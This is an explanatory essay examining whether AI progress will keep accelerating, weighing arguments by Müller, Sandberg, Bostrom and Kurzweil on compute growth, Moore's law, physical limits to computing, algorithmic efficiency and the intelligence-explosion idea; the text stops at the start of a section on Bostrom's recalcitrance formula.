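# Will Progress in Artificial Intelligence Keep Accelerating? The Arguments of Sandberg, Müller and Bostrom, and the Evidence Since

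## What it would mean for AI progress to keep accelerating

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, driving a car or proving a theorem. AI systems have improved a great deal since about 2010. Some researchers expect the improvement to keep speeding up, and others expect it to slow. Forecasts of when machines will match people at most jobs, and of how much warning anyone will get, depend heavily on who is right.

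Three researchers who have all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford wrote well-known texts on the question. Vincent Müller, a philosopher now at Erlangen, gave a German lecture on exponential growth, *In 30 Schritten zum Mond?* ("To the Moon in 30 Steps?", 2018). He then wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020). Anders Sandberg reviewed mathematical models of runaway growth in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and later argued in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that computers are still far from the physical limits on their speed. Nick Bostrom estimated when computers would match the human brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and described how machine intelligence might speed up its own improvement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also polled experts on when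 machines would reach human-level intelligence, with Sandberg in 2011 and with Müller in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The three never wrote a joint argument, and their claims are not all the same.

### Inputs, abilities and rates

Most AI systems today come from machine learning. A developer sets up a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a computer works through stored examples, changing the values slightly as it goes so that the program's answers improve. Training uses compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making or running a system), stored data, money and researchers' labour, and these are the inputs to AI. Abilities are what the finished system can do.

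People who argue about AI progress often treat three questions as one: whether inputs are growing, whether abilities are improving, and whether either is happening at an increasing rate. A laboratory that doubles its spending every year has growing inputs, whether or not its systems improve. If each doubling produces the same gain on some test, abilities also improve, but at a constant pace. A better training method can raise abilities without extra compute.

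Superintelligence is the far end of the scale of ability. In 1998 Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, he did not consider them intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Müller and Bostrom quote a similar definition from the 2014 book: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

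Neither definition includes speed, so superintelligence could result from long, steady progress. Speed does matter in the related idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines at about the human level build more intelligent machines, which then build even more intelligent ones. Even here, Müller and Bostrom present acceleration only as a further possibility, writing of growth well beyond human ability and "perhaps even an accelerating rate of growth".

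### Weak and strong acceleration

Weak acceleration means that each year adds more than the year before, while strong acceleration means that the growth rate rises, so the doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) keeps getting shorter. The table follows three quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | No acceleration | Weak acceleration | Doublings so far (weak) | Strong acceleration | Doublings so far (strong) |
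|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 5 | 720 | 9.5 |

The quantity without acceleration gains one unit a year. The weakly accelerating one doubles every year. The strongly accelerating one doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on, so its doubling time falls from twelve months to less than five. The columns of doublings correspond to a chart with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Steady doubling appears there as a straight line, and strong acceleration as a curve that bends upward.

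Weak acceleration requires only that each gain be larger than the last. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 meet this condition, although their growth rate drops from 300 per cent to 56 per cent. A field could therefore accelerate in the weak sense while its curve on a logarithmic chart was flattening.

A growth rate can also rise once and then stay constant. Suppose a quantity doubled every two years until 2010 and has doubled every six months since. On a logarithmic chart, its growth forms two straight lines that meet at a corner. The quantity accelerated strongly at the corner and only weakly before and after it, so one such corner is not enough evidence that AI *keeps* accelerating strongly.

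Writers on the subject seldom specify which sense they mean. Sandberg's *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists what different authors mean by a "technological singularity", a loose name for several kinds of drastic technological change. He made the list because he thought mixing these meanings caused confusion. Yet the first item on the list, accelerating change, combines the weak and strong senses by covering "exponential or superexponential" growth.

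### Thirty steps to the Moon

Müller illustrates exponential growth with a walk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that someone whose first step was one metre long, and whose every later step was double the one before, would reach the Moon within 30 steps.

After n steps the walker has covered 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 metres. That is about 268,000 kilometres after 28 steps, 537,000 after 29 and 1.07 million after 30. The Moon is 384,400 kilometres away on average, so the walker passes it during the 29th step and ends the 30th at nearly three times that distance.

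In the 2018 lecture Müller told the story slightly differently. The first step is just "normal", 29 steps cover half the way and the thirtieth covers the rest, which fits a first step of about 36 centimetres. The discrepancy hardly matters, because cutting the first step by almost two thirds delays the arrival by only about a step and a half.

The example surprises people because each step is one metre longer than all the earlier steps put together, so most of the journey happens at the very end. The distance always doubles in one step, though an onlooker might think that something had changed. If the steps all take equally long, this is only weak acceleration. For strong acceleration, the steps would have to get quicker. If the first step took an hour, the second half an hour, the third a quarter of an hour and so on, the walker would pass any given distance in less than two hours. Mathematicians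 call this a finite-time singularity.

Müller nevertheless uses the German word for acceleration, *Beschleunigung*, for the steady case. He said in the lecture that a dollar bought about a thousand times as much computing in 2017 as in 2000, compared this to the walk, and predicted that the development would accelerate further. A thousandfold increase over 17 years is ten doublings, or one about every 20 months (he gives 18). His figures illustrate weak acceleration and give no evidence of the strong kind.

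Müller himself raises a second difficulty with the walk. The steps and the distance to the Moon are both measured in metres, but computing power and intelligence have no common unit. He cites Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who compared the field's optimists to the first ape that climbed a tree and counted it as progress towards the Moon. Climbing does gain height, but only up to a point. Judging whether extra compute is more like the doubling steps or the taller trees requires evidence about abilities, which a growth curve for processors does not provide.

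### Moore's law

The best-known doubling in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965 Moore noted that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. It is unclear exactly what the law states, as Bostrom complained in 1998. What doubles might be the number of transistors in a given area or the speed of the chip, and the period might be one year, two years or whatever the latest data show. Over a decade, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, and every 24 months by 32.

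Bostrom proposed using the name "Moore's law" for growth in price-performance, meaning computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Twenty years later Sandberg, who also found the usual formulations incompatible, chose almost the same measure, operations per second per dollar. Price-performance is more useful for AI than the other versions because developers can join many chips together and care mostly about the total cost.

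Moore's law describes weak acceleration for any fixed doubling time. In 1998, Bostrom wrote that the doubling time had fallen from two years to 18 months about fifteen years earlier, and that the most recent data pointed to 12 months, which would be strong acceleration. But in his own note on the law, the doubling time starts at one year, lengthens to two and then returns to about one. This fluctuation gave a reader in 1998 little reason to expect the doubling time to keep falling.

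Fast growth is also easy to mistake for strong acceleration. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which he called "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, with its doubling every 18 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that rate, the cost halves roughly every three and a half months. This is much faster than Moore's law, but it isn't strong acceleration as long as the rate stays at tenfold a year.

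### How the scale changes the answer

Ability has no unit of measurement, unlike dollars, chips and bytes. The same post by Altman, *Three Observations*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also wrote, in a line that Windows Central reproduced in *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

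If both statements are true and resources double every year, then over the same years resources accelerate weakly, value accelerates strongly, and intelligence does not accelerate, because as the logarithm of resources it rises by the same amount each year. Altman's relations are rough, and he has a commercial interest in the one about value, but the arithmetic does not depend on who proposed them.

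Exam scores raise the same problem. A system that halves its errors on a test every year might score 50 per cent, then 75, then 87.5, then about 94. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5 to about 6, so progress seems to be slowing. But the number of questions the system answers per mistake doubles each year, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, so by that measure progress is exponential. Both measures are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. A pupil's grade depends on the score, while a bank that wants to let the system run unattended cares about the number of transactions between errors.

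There may be no single scale for measuring AI progress. Müller and Bostrom thought it unclear what counts as progress in AI and whether anyone can rank intelligence along one dimension. They worked around the problem by asking about high-level machine intelligence, by which they meant a machine that does most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. In his lecture, Müller compared the ranking problem to football, where team A beating B and B beating C does not mean that A would beat C. He suggested that intelligence might have two dimensions, success at a task and flexibility across tasks. A chess computer would then rank very high on success and close to zero on flexibility.

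Whether AI progress will keep accelerating is still a meaningful question, but the claim that "AI abilities are accelerating" is incomplete until the speaker names the task and the unit of measurement. The unit should preferably be one that people care about for other reasons, such as hours of skilled work.

### The encyclopedia passage and its revision

In section 2.10.1 of the 2020 edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, directly after the walking example, Müller writes that most progress in AI is "readily attributable" to processors faster "by degrees of magnitude", larger storage and higher investment, citing his 2018 lecture. For "the actual acceleration and its speeds" he refers to his survey with Bostrom and a policy paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. He then cites Sandberg's argument that progress "will continue for some time".

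These references address different questions. The lecture explains past progress by the growth of inputs. In the survey, experts estimated when high-level machine intelligence would exist and how likely superintelligence would be within two and within thirty years after that. Their answers bear on the speed of one future stretch of progress, but they were not asked whether progress was speeding up. Sandberg's paper (published online in October 2018 and in a journal issue in March 2019, the year Müller gives) is about the speed of computation. Sandberg writes in its first sentence that it is "controversial" whether a long-term trend towards accelerated change exists. The passage makes a fair case that inputs have grown and may keep growing, but it offers much less evidence on whether abilities accelerate.

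The same section does contain one piece of evidence for strong acceleration, which concerns computing power, an input to AI progress. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that AI would pass out of human control in a "singularity" by 2045, had relied on computing power doubling about every two years. Müller compares this with Amodei and Hernandez's estimate that the computing power available to train a single AI system doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That gave a 300,000-fold increase, whereas Kurzweil's rate would have given a sevenfold one. Müller explains that Kurzweil tracked the computing power that a fixed sum buys, while AI companies had far larger sums to spend.

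The passage is in section 2.8.1 of the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Müller kept the walk and, almost word for word, the sentence about processors, storage and investment. In a new background section he also credits better algorithms. He replaced the estimate by Amodei and Hernandez and the reference to Sandberg's paper with the claim that since about 2010 computing power "is accelerating faster than predicted by Kurzweil". He gives three causes: much cheaper computation, much greater investment and the relative success of "scaling laws", regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. He now uses the survey with Bostrom only for comparison with a later poll, to show that experts have changed their estimates.

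Kurzweil's curve, as Müller presents it, was a steady doubling every two years. Growth faster than that must have sped up at some point, so the new sentence implies strong acceleration in computing power at least once. The sentence fits either a single step up around 2010 followed by steady growth or a rate that is still rising, and Müller does not specify which. He is more guarded about abilities, writing only that, as a result, AI systems have passed many benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

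## The argument from faster processors, larger storage and higher investment

The compute that goes into an AI system depends on how much computing power a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends. Because the two multiply, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and spending doubles every year, compute grows eightfold every two years. Cheap storage lets developers keep more of the examples used in machine learning. Researchers who explain AI progress by these inputs argue that abilities improved when the inputs grew and stalled when they didn't. They add that the inputs can keep growing for a long time, so abilities should keep improving.

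Some of the best evidence for the historical claim comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when AI research nearly came to a standstill. Bostrom quotes an explanation from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful, AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers. In the 1970s they could afford $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. By the 1990s much of the work ran on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. A dollar bought more computing each year, but researchers had fewer dollars for each machine, so for decades AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), which Moravec likened to the brainpower of an insect. Personal computers then reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive themselves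 long distances.

Researchers kept devising programs throughout the slump, so new ideas alone were evidently not enough to end it. But the funding cuts that pushed them onto cheaper machines presumably also left less money for salaries, so slow processors may not have been the only cause of the slump.

Investment in AI recovered after 2010. Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch told TIME that, until then, the common view was that larger models would bring diminishing returns. When researchers found otherwise, developers spent more and more on training. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over the Last Decade*, the compute used in training doubled every four to nine months between 2010 and 2022, while chips only kept pace with Moore's law. Developers made up the difference by using graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, and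 by connecting more and more of them.

Training compute grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, according to figures in Müller's 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. That is about 18 doublings, and Moore's law accounts for fewer than three of them. By this rough estimate, most of the growth came from larger budgets, bigger clusters and longer training runs, although Müller puts processors first in his list.

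Bostrom had not foreseen this. In 1998 he noted that a government supercomputer only twice as fast as the existing record holder cost $94 million, and he concluded that even massive extra funding would bring little in the short term. That was true of the world's largest machines, but AI researchers worked on much cheaper ones, so extra funding could still have bought them much more computing power.

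### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used the growth of computing to predict when specific advances would happen. According to Müller's encyclopedia entry, he expected supercomputers to match the computing capacity of a human brain by 2010, people to be able to copy their minds onto computers by 2030, and the singularity to come in 2045. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that all of humanity, which he counts as ten billion brains, performs 10²⁶. He expected the computing capacity of one brain to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

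AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind 2045 from the book. Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second (his range extends to 10²⁹), as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil calls the singularity.

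AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found the last step arbitrary. If computers matching the capacity of all human brains combined in the early 2030s would not transform the world, it is unclear why a billion times that capacity is the right threshold. Kurzweil also compares the computers built in one year with all the brains in existence, which is a small error if computers last only a few years.

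The timetable also depends on strong acceleration. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, yearly production has to grow by a factor of a million to a billion. That is 20 to 30 doublings in about 14 years, or one every six to eight months. Kurzweil's singularity would arrive in the 2050s or 2060s if production doubled every year, and no earlier than the 2070s if it doubled every two years, the pace Müller attributes to him.

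Kurzweil had a reason to expect shorter doubling times. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He attributed this to a "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance speeds up later ones.

Ray Kurzweil compared his mobile phone with the computer he had shared as a student at MIT in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar that he expected the industry to repeat within 25 years. Such a gain takes about thirty doublings, a calculation that Business Insider quotes him using to explain exponential growth. The first billionfold gain had taken about four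 decades, so he was expecting the doubling time to fall from roughly 16 months to 10. He did not think the end of Moore's law would stop the trend, because shrinking components was only the latest of five technologies that had sustained it.

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. In Edge's *The Singularity* he acknowledged that people disputed the software more than the hardware. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the rates of progress in hardware and software, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. Computing power turned out to matter as much as Kurzweil said, but for a different reason. Developers in the 2010s and 2020s mostly used it to train networks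 on huge stores of text and images, and made little use of brain scans.

### Bostrom's estimates of the brain

Bostrom also asked when computers would match the brain, but he used a range of estimates. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to one another. A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, each worth perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these numbers gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as close to a maximum because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy. For example, large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

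His lower figure came from Moravec, who observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a machine vision program needs 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex patches of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He compared such programs with the human retina, which does a similar job, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. That gave 10¹⁴ operations per second, a thousandth of Bostrom's upper figure.

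Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence would probably require between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². He calculated that, if Moore's law held, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use machines that powerful.

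Even large errors in the estimate of the brain's processing power change the predicted date fairly little. A thousandfold error is only ten doublings, so it shifts the date by ten to fifteen years. Much higher estimates don't shift it much further. According to Grace (2015), Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. In a postscript to his paper, Bostrom mentions a still more detailed simulation that would take 2 × 10¹⁹. That is fewer than 18 doublings above Moravec's figure, or 18 to 26 years at the rates Bostrom assumed.

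An error about the doubling time matters more, because it lengthens each of those steps. By 2009 Moravec thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that matching the brain would take another 20 to 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier forecast of cheap brain-level machines in the 2020s.

In October 2005 Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The hardware had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power on the schedule Bostrom had forecast, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In his defence, he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines, and neural networks were improving fast by 2015. Even so, matching the brain's raw computing power did not by itself produce human-level AI. In 2008 Bostrom explained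 that he had set out only the case *for* expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that he put the chance of it by 2033 below 50 per cent.

### Müller's five assumptions

Müller said in his lecture that AI had changed so much within a few years essentially because computers had become faster. He also credited the growth of data, since machines could draw on far more of it and combine more kinds. He did not name higher investment as a cause; it appears only in the encyclopedia entry that cites the lecture. He discussed progress only up to human-level AI.

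Müller criticized the argument more strongly than the encyclopedia's one sentence suggests. Kurzweil had drawn a chart of computer speed rising past the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. Müller asked how anyone would know that two people are twice as clever as one, and joked that they are usually half as clever. He considered the idea that speed equals intelligence discredited. But he thought critics went too far when they dismissed the whole forecast for that reason, because the growth in computing was real and had enormous effects.

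The second half of the lecture lists five things that must be true for more speed and data to bring AI to the human level.

| Assumption | Müller's verdict | His reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has one dimension and is measurable | Somewhat problematic | A chess computer excels at one task and can do nothing else |
| AI can manage without cognitive science, the study of how natural minds work | Possible, but it would surprise him | Footballers turned out to solve a harder problem than chess champions |
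| Computation is enough for cognition | Clearly false | Intelligence probably needs interaction with the physical world |
| Present techniques are good enough and will scale up | Perhaps | Engineers can build an aircraft wing ten metres long, but not one a kilometre long |
| Techniques that work in the laboratory will become usable products | Nobody knows yet | Nuclear fusion works in principle and still supplies no power |

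In the printed summary, Müller predicts that the assumptions will turn out to be dubious. Two of his doubts have since weakened, because developers relied on techniques that did scale and needed little cognitive science. In the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that scaling often took machine-learning systems from about 10 per cent of human performance to beyond the human level within a few years. His doubt about the physical world has held up better. He notes in the same entry that typical industrial robots still follow fixed scripts with hardly any sensing. He leaves open whether AI is on course for general intelligence.

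### How far computers are from the physical limits

To assess how much further inputs can grow, Sandberg begins with physics. Every step of a computation moves a physical system from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how fast this can happen. The shortest possible time is πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so a system with more energy can change faster.

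Sandberg cites a physical limit on computing speed that Lloyd published in 2000. A one-kilogram computer could perform at most 2E/πħ, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second, where E is the energy contained in its mass (about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, from E = mc²). Lloyd's computer fills one litre and holds about 10³¹ bits. It would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so it is not a realistic engineering target.

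Ordinary matter has a much lower limit, about 10¹⁵ transitions per second. Above that, the energy involved exceeds the energy of chemical bonds and the machine starts to break up. Single semiconductor and optical switches change state in about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), a thousand times slower than the limit. Complete processors are slower still, at a few billion cycles a second. Sandberg estimates that current computers are about 100,000 times slower than ordinary matter permits.

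Very fast computers must be very small. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and only 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of that time. Parts that must exchange signals within one cycle can't be further apart than light travels in that cycle. Matter can probably store no more than about one bit per atom, so the most information within reach shrinks with the cube of the cycle time. A processor that runs ten times faster can access only a thousandth as many bits in each cycle.

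Sandberg also estimated how far price-performance could improve, by fitting S-shaped curves to historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He calls this method pessimistic because an S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling, so fitting one assumes that growth will end. His median estimate was that price-performance could still improve by 20 orders of magnitude, and he put the chance of at least a 100,000-fold improvement at 95 per cent. That figure matches the earlier 100,000 only by coincidence. The earlier one is for the speed of a component, whereas price-performance can also grow because chips get cheaper.

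These estimates are extremely uncertain. An S-shaped curve far below its ceiling is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. A logistic curve, the most common type, still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate when it has reached one per cent of its ceiling. Past data therefore contain little information about where the ceiling is. Sandberg's median and his cautious figure are 15 orders of magnitude apart. Müller's lecture leaves out this uncertainty. He says Sandberg expects a further increase of roughly 100,000, which turns a lower bound into a forecast. His reference for the figure is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof Sandberg wrote with several colleagues.

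### Room to grow and speed of growth

Sandberg estimates how far hardware is from its physical limits, but not how quickly it will approach them. A 100,000-fold improvement takes about 17 doublings, which is 25 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months and 66 years at one every four years. The same physical limits allow both rates, though price-performance grows well under half as fast in the second case. Bostrom had made the same point in 1998. He wrote that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it, and that "it will still not tell us *when* it will happen". He trusted Moore's law for only about 15 more years.

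Sandberg's answer is economic. Companies pay for faster computing because it is valuable. In some markets the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, so it can be rational to buy more speed than would otherwise be efficient. He cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Manufacturers also learn to make chips at lower cost as they build more of them, and cheap chips create new uses that raise demand. He calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because the whole industry plans around it. He thinks economies of scale might keep raising the performance that a dollar buys even if the technology stopped improving.

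Kurzweil's and Bostrom's histories support this. Computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without slowing down. In 1998, Bostrom expected existing silicon technology to reach its limit in about 2007, but he did not expect growth to end then.

Demand explains why somebody will pay for the next doubling, but it does not determine what that doubling will cost. When Bostrom wrote, a new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on chip research. These figures had all been rising, and he warned that progress could slow when funding levelled out, "as it sooner or later will". So the physics removes one reason to expect an early end to growth in computing, but it does not support expecting growth at the old rate, let alone a rising one.

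### Signals, sensors and time compression

Sandberg expects no large gain in signal speed, because signals already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light in optical fibre and at nearly full speed by radio. Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, can still grow. Users' bandwidth has been rising by about 50 per cent a year, and at that rate connections would reach their physical limits before the end of the century. This growth is slightly slower than Moore's law, so computers can generate data faster than networks can move it.

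A camera that takes pictures a thousand times faster collects a thousandth of the light for each one, and at some point random noise hides the image. Machinery is even slower than sensors. If a robot arm needs a tenth of a second to respond, a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in that time. Fast computing therefore helps small systems in bright, busy surroundings more than large systems that depend on weak signals.

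Sandberg calls the result time compression. Computing tasks take less and less time while people, machinery and the physical world continue at roughly the same pace. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice any change.

Faster processors often bring gains at a threshold, when they become fast enough for a particular task. Planning a car journey can take minutes, so computers of the 1990s were fast enough for it. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and according to Sandberg, computing became fast enough in 2006 for cars to drive themselves in natural environments. The decision to deploy an airbag must be made within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Steady growth in computing can therefore produce a sudden jump in what machines can do, followed by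 smaller gains. A series of such jumps might look like strong acceleration even if the hardware's doubling time stayed the same.

Once time compression makes calculation nearly instant, a project's speed depends on whatever is still slow, such as a laboratory experiment, a delivery or a human decision. Sandberg gives the example of software that interacts with people or its environment. It may run extremely fast but still take a long time to test, because its faults show up only at the pace of the outside world. If AI research depends on steps like these, it will speed up by less than the chips do.

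### Faster machines and cleverer machines

In his lecture, Müller quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put the best-known objection to the whole argument this way: a dog that thinks fast is still a dog. Müller was less sure, and said he would feel uneasy around a dog that thought massively faster than he did and would wonder whether he still had it under control. Someone who could think while everyone else moved in slow motion would usually be well ahead of them.

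Bostrom had given a similar answer in 1998. If a machine had human-level intelligence and engineers doubled the speed of its hardware every 18 months, then after 15 years it would do a thousand years of human thinking in one year, even if nobody had improved its program. He called this "weak superintelligence", meaning roughly human abilities at a much higher speed. But both replies start with a mind that is already capable, so they show what speed would add to intelligence but leave open whether speed could produce it.

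Extra speed achieves very little on some problems, and Müller uses games as his example. Noughts and crosses has about 5,500 positions, so a computer can work out the best move in every one. For chess he gives a figure of about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need around 3 × 10²¹ years, and one 100,000 times faster would still need 3 × 10¹⁶. A chess position usually offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move a computer looks ahead multiplies the work by 35, and 100,000 times as much computing lets it look only about three moves further. Exponential growth in hardware therefore brings only steady growth in how far ahead the computer can look. Computers beat the best players because programmers also found ways to ignore most of the possible moves.

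Acting fast can even make decisions worse. Sandberg recalls that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war, fought 40 years earlier. Trading programs had reacted before anyone could check what the message meant. Faster processors speed up the calculation behind a decision, but the information it needs may arrive no faster than before.

More computing improves a system's answers only if a method can use it to produce better ones. For most of the history of AI, researchers had such methods for narrow problems like chess. Machine learning extended them to language and images, and since about 2010 larger models trained on more data have kept getting better. That trend is a much stronger reply to Walsh than a comparison between chips and brains, but it concerns one family of methods. As Müller's example of the aircraft wing illustrates, a design can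 scale well for a long time and then stop.

### Credit for hardware and credit for ideas

Those methods also cause progress, which makes it harder to attribute that progress to hardware. Researchers measure the methods' contribution as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Halving the calculation a program needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the computer's speed. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

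Sandberg gives the fast Fourier transform as an example. This method for splitting a signal into its frequencies cut the work for N data points from about N² steps to about N log N. For a million points, it takes roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a saving of about 50,000-fold. Moore's law, at one doubling every 18 months, would take 23 years to deliver the same gain.

He also cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that gains from better algorithms are often 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. If hardware contributed ten doublings, algorithms would have contributed another five to ten, and hardware's share of the total would be between a half and two thirds. Müller's phrase "most progress" is therefore accurate except at the lower end of that range.

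Some algorithms have known limits. Sorting a list of N items by comparing them takes at least about N log N steps on one processor. Spreading the work over many processors helps with only some tasks. A million processors can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of results, and so on. But when each step of a calculation needs the answer to the one before, as in tracing how three planets move under one another's gravity, extra processors cannot reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

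These limits apply to exactly defined problems, and practical problems are rarely defined so exactly. Engineers can approximate, use some special feature of their data or settle for a method that usually works. Circuit designers, for instance, routinely solve cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, although mathematicians expect that no efficient method exists for all cases. Sandberg therefore thinks the distance to the algorithmic limits is harder to estimate than the distance to the physical ones. Nobody can schedule improvements in algorithms either, because predicting an insight is often as hard as having it.

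A defender of hardware can answer that algorithms become useful only when hardware is powerful enough to run them well. Bostrom's 1998 paper unintentionally illustrates this. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale, because training times rose dramatically with size. Developers still use backpropagation, but to train vastly larger networks. Faster parallel processors and far more data did much to make the method powerful.

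Better algorithms also contributed to progress in AI, alongside faster processors, larger storage and higher investment. In the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller names the transformer, a network design well suited to language, among the algorithmic advances behind the success of machine learning. Good methods also gave investors a reason to pay for more hardware, since nobody would have spent so much on larger models without evidence that size helped. AI Impacts points out that good software can make up for hardware weaker than the brain, and that better hardware can make up for weaker software.

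Hardware and algorithms multiply each other's effect, so researchers can tell how much each contributed to rising abilities only by measuring them separately. The difference matters most for forecasts. A developer can plan next year's chips and budget with some confidence, but if a third to a half of past progress came from better algorithms, anyone who extends the curves for processors, storage and investment is also assuming that researchers will keep finding new methods at the same pace.

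## The argument that AI progress feeds on itself

A forecast that extrapolates trends in processors and investment assumes that people, not AI systems, do the research. If AI systems could do it, each improvement in AI would also increase the research capacity available to produce the next one.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

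His reasoning supports the first round of improvement much better than it supports the explosion. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the size of the last. Ability then rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never reaches 2. If instead every machine is 10 per cent better than its designer and takes a year to build, ability grows by a steady 10 per cent a year, which is only weak acceleration. Sandberg quotes Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay gave the technological singularity its name, as also expecting more intelligent machines to create their successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each round gains and how long it takes.

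### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom puts the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

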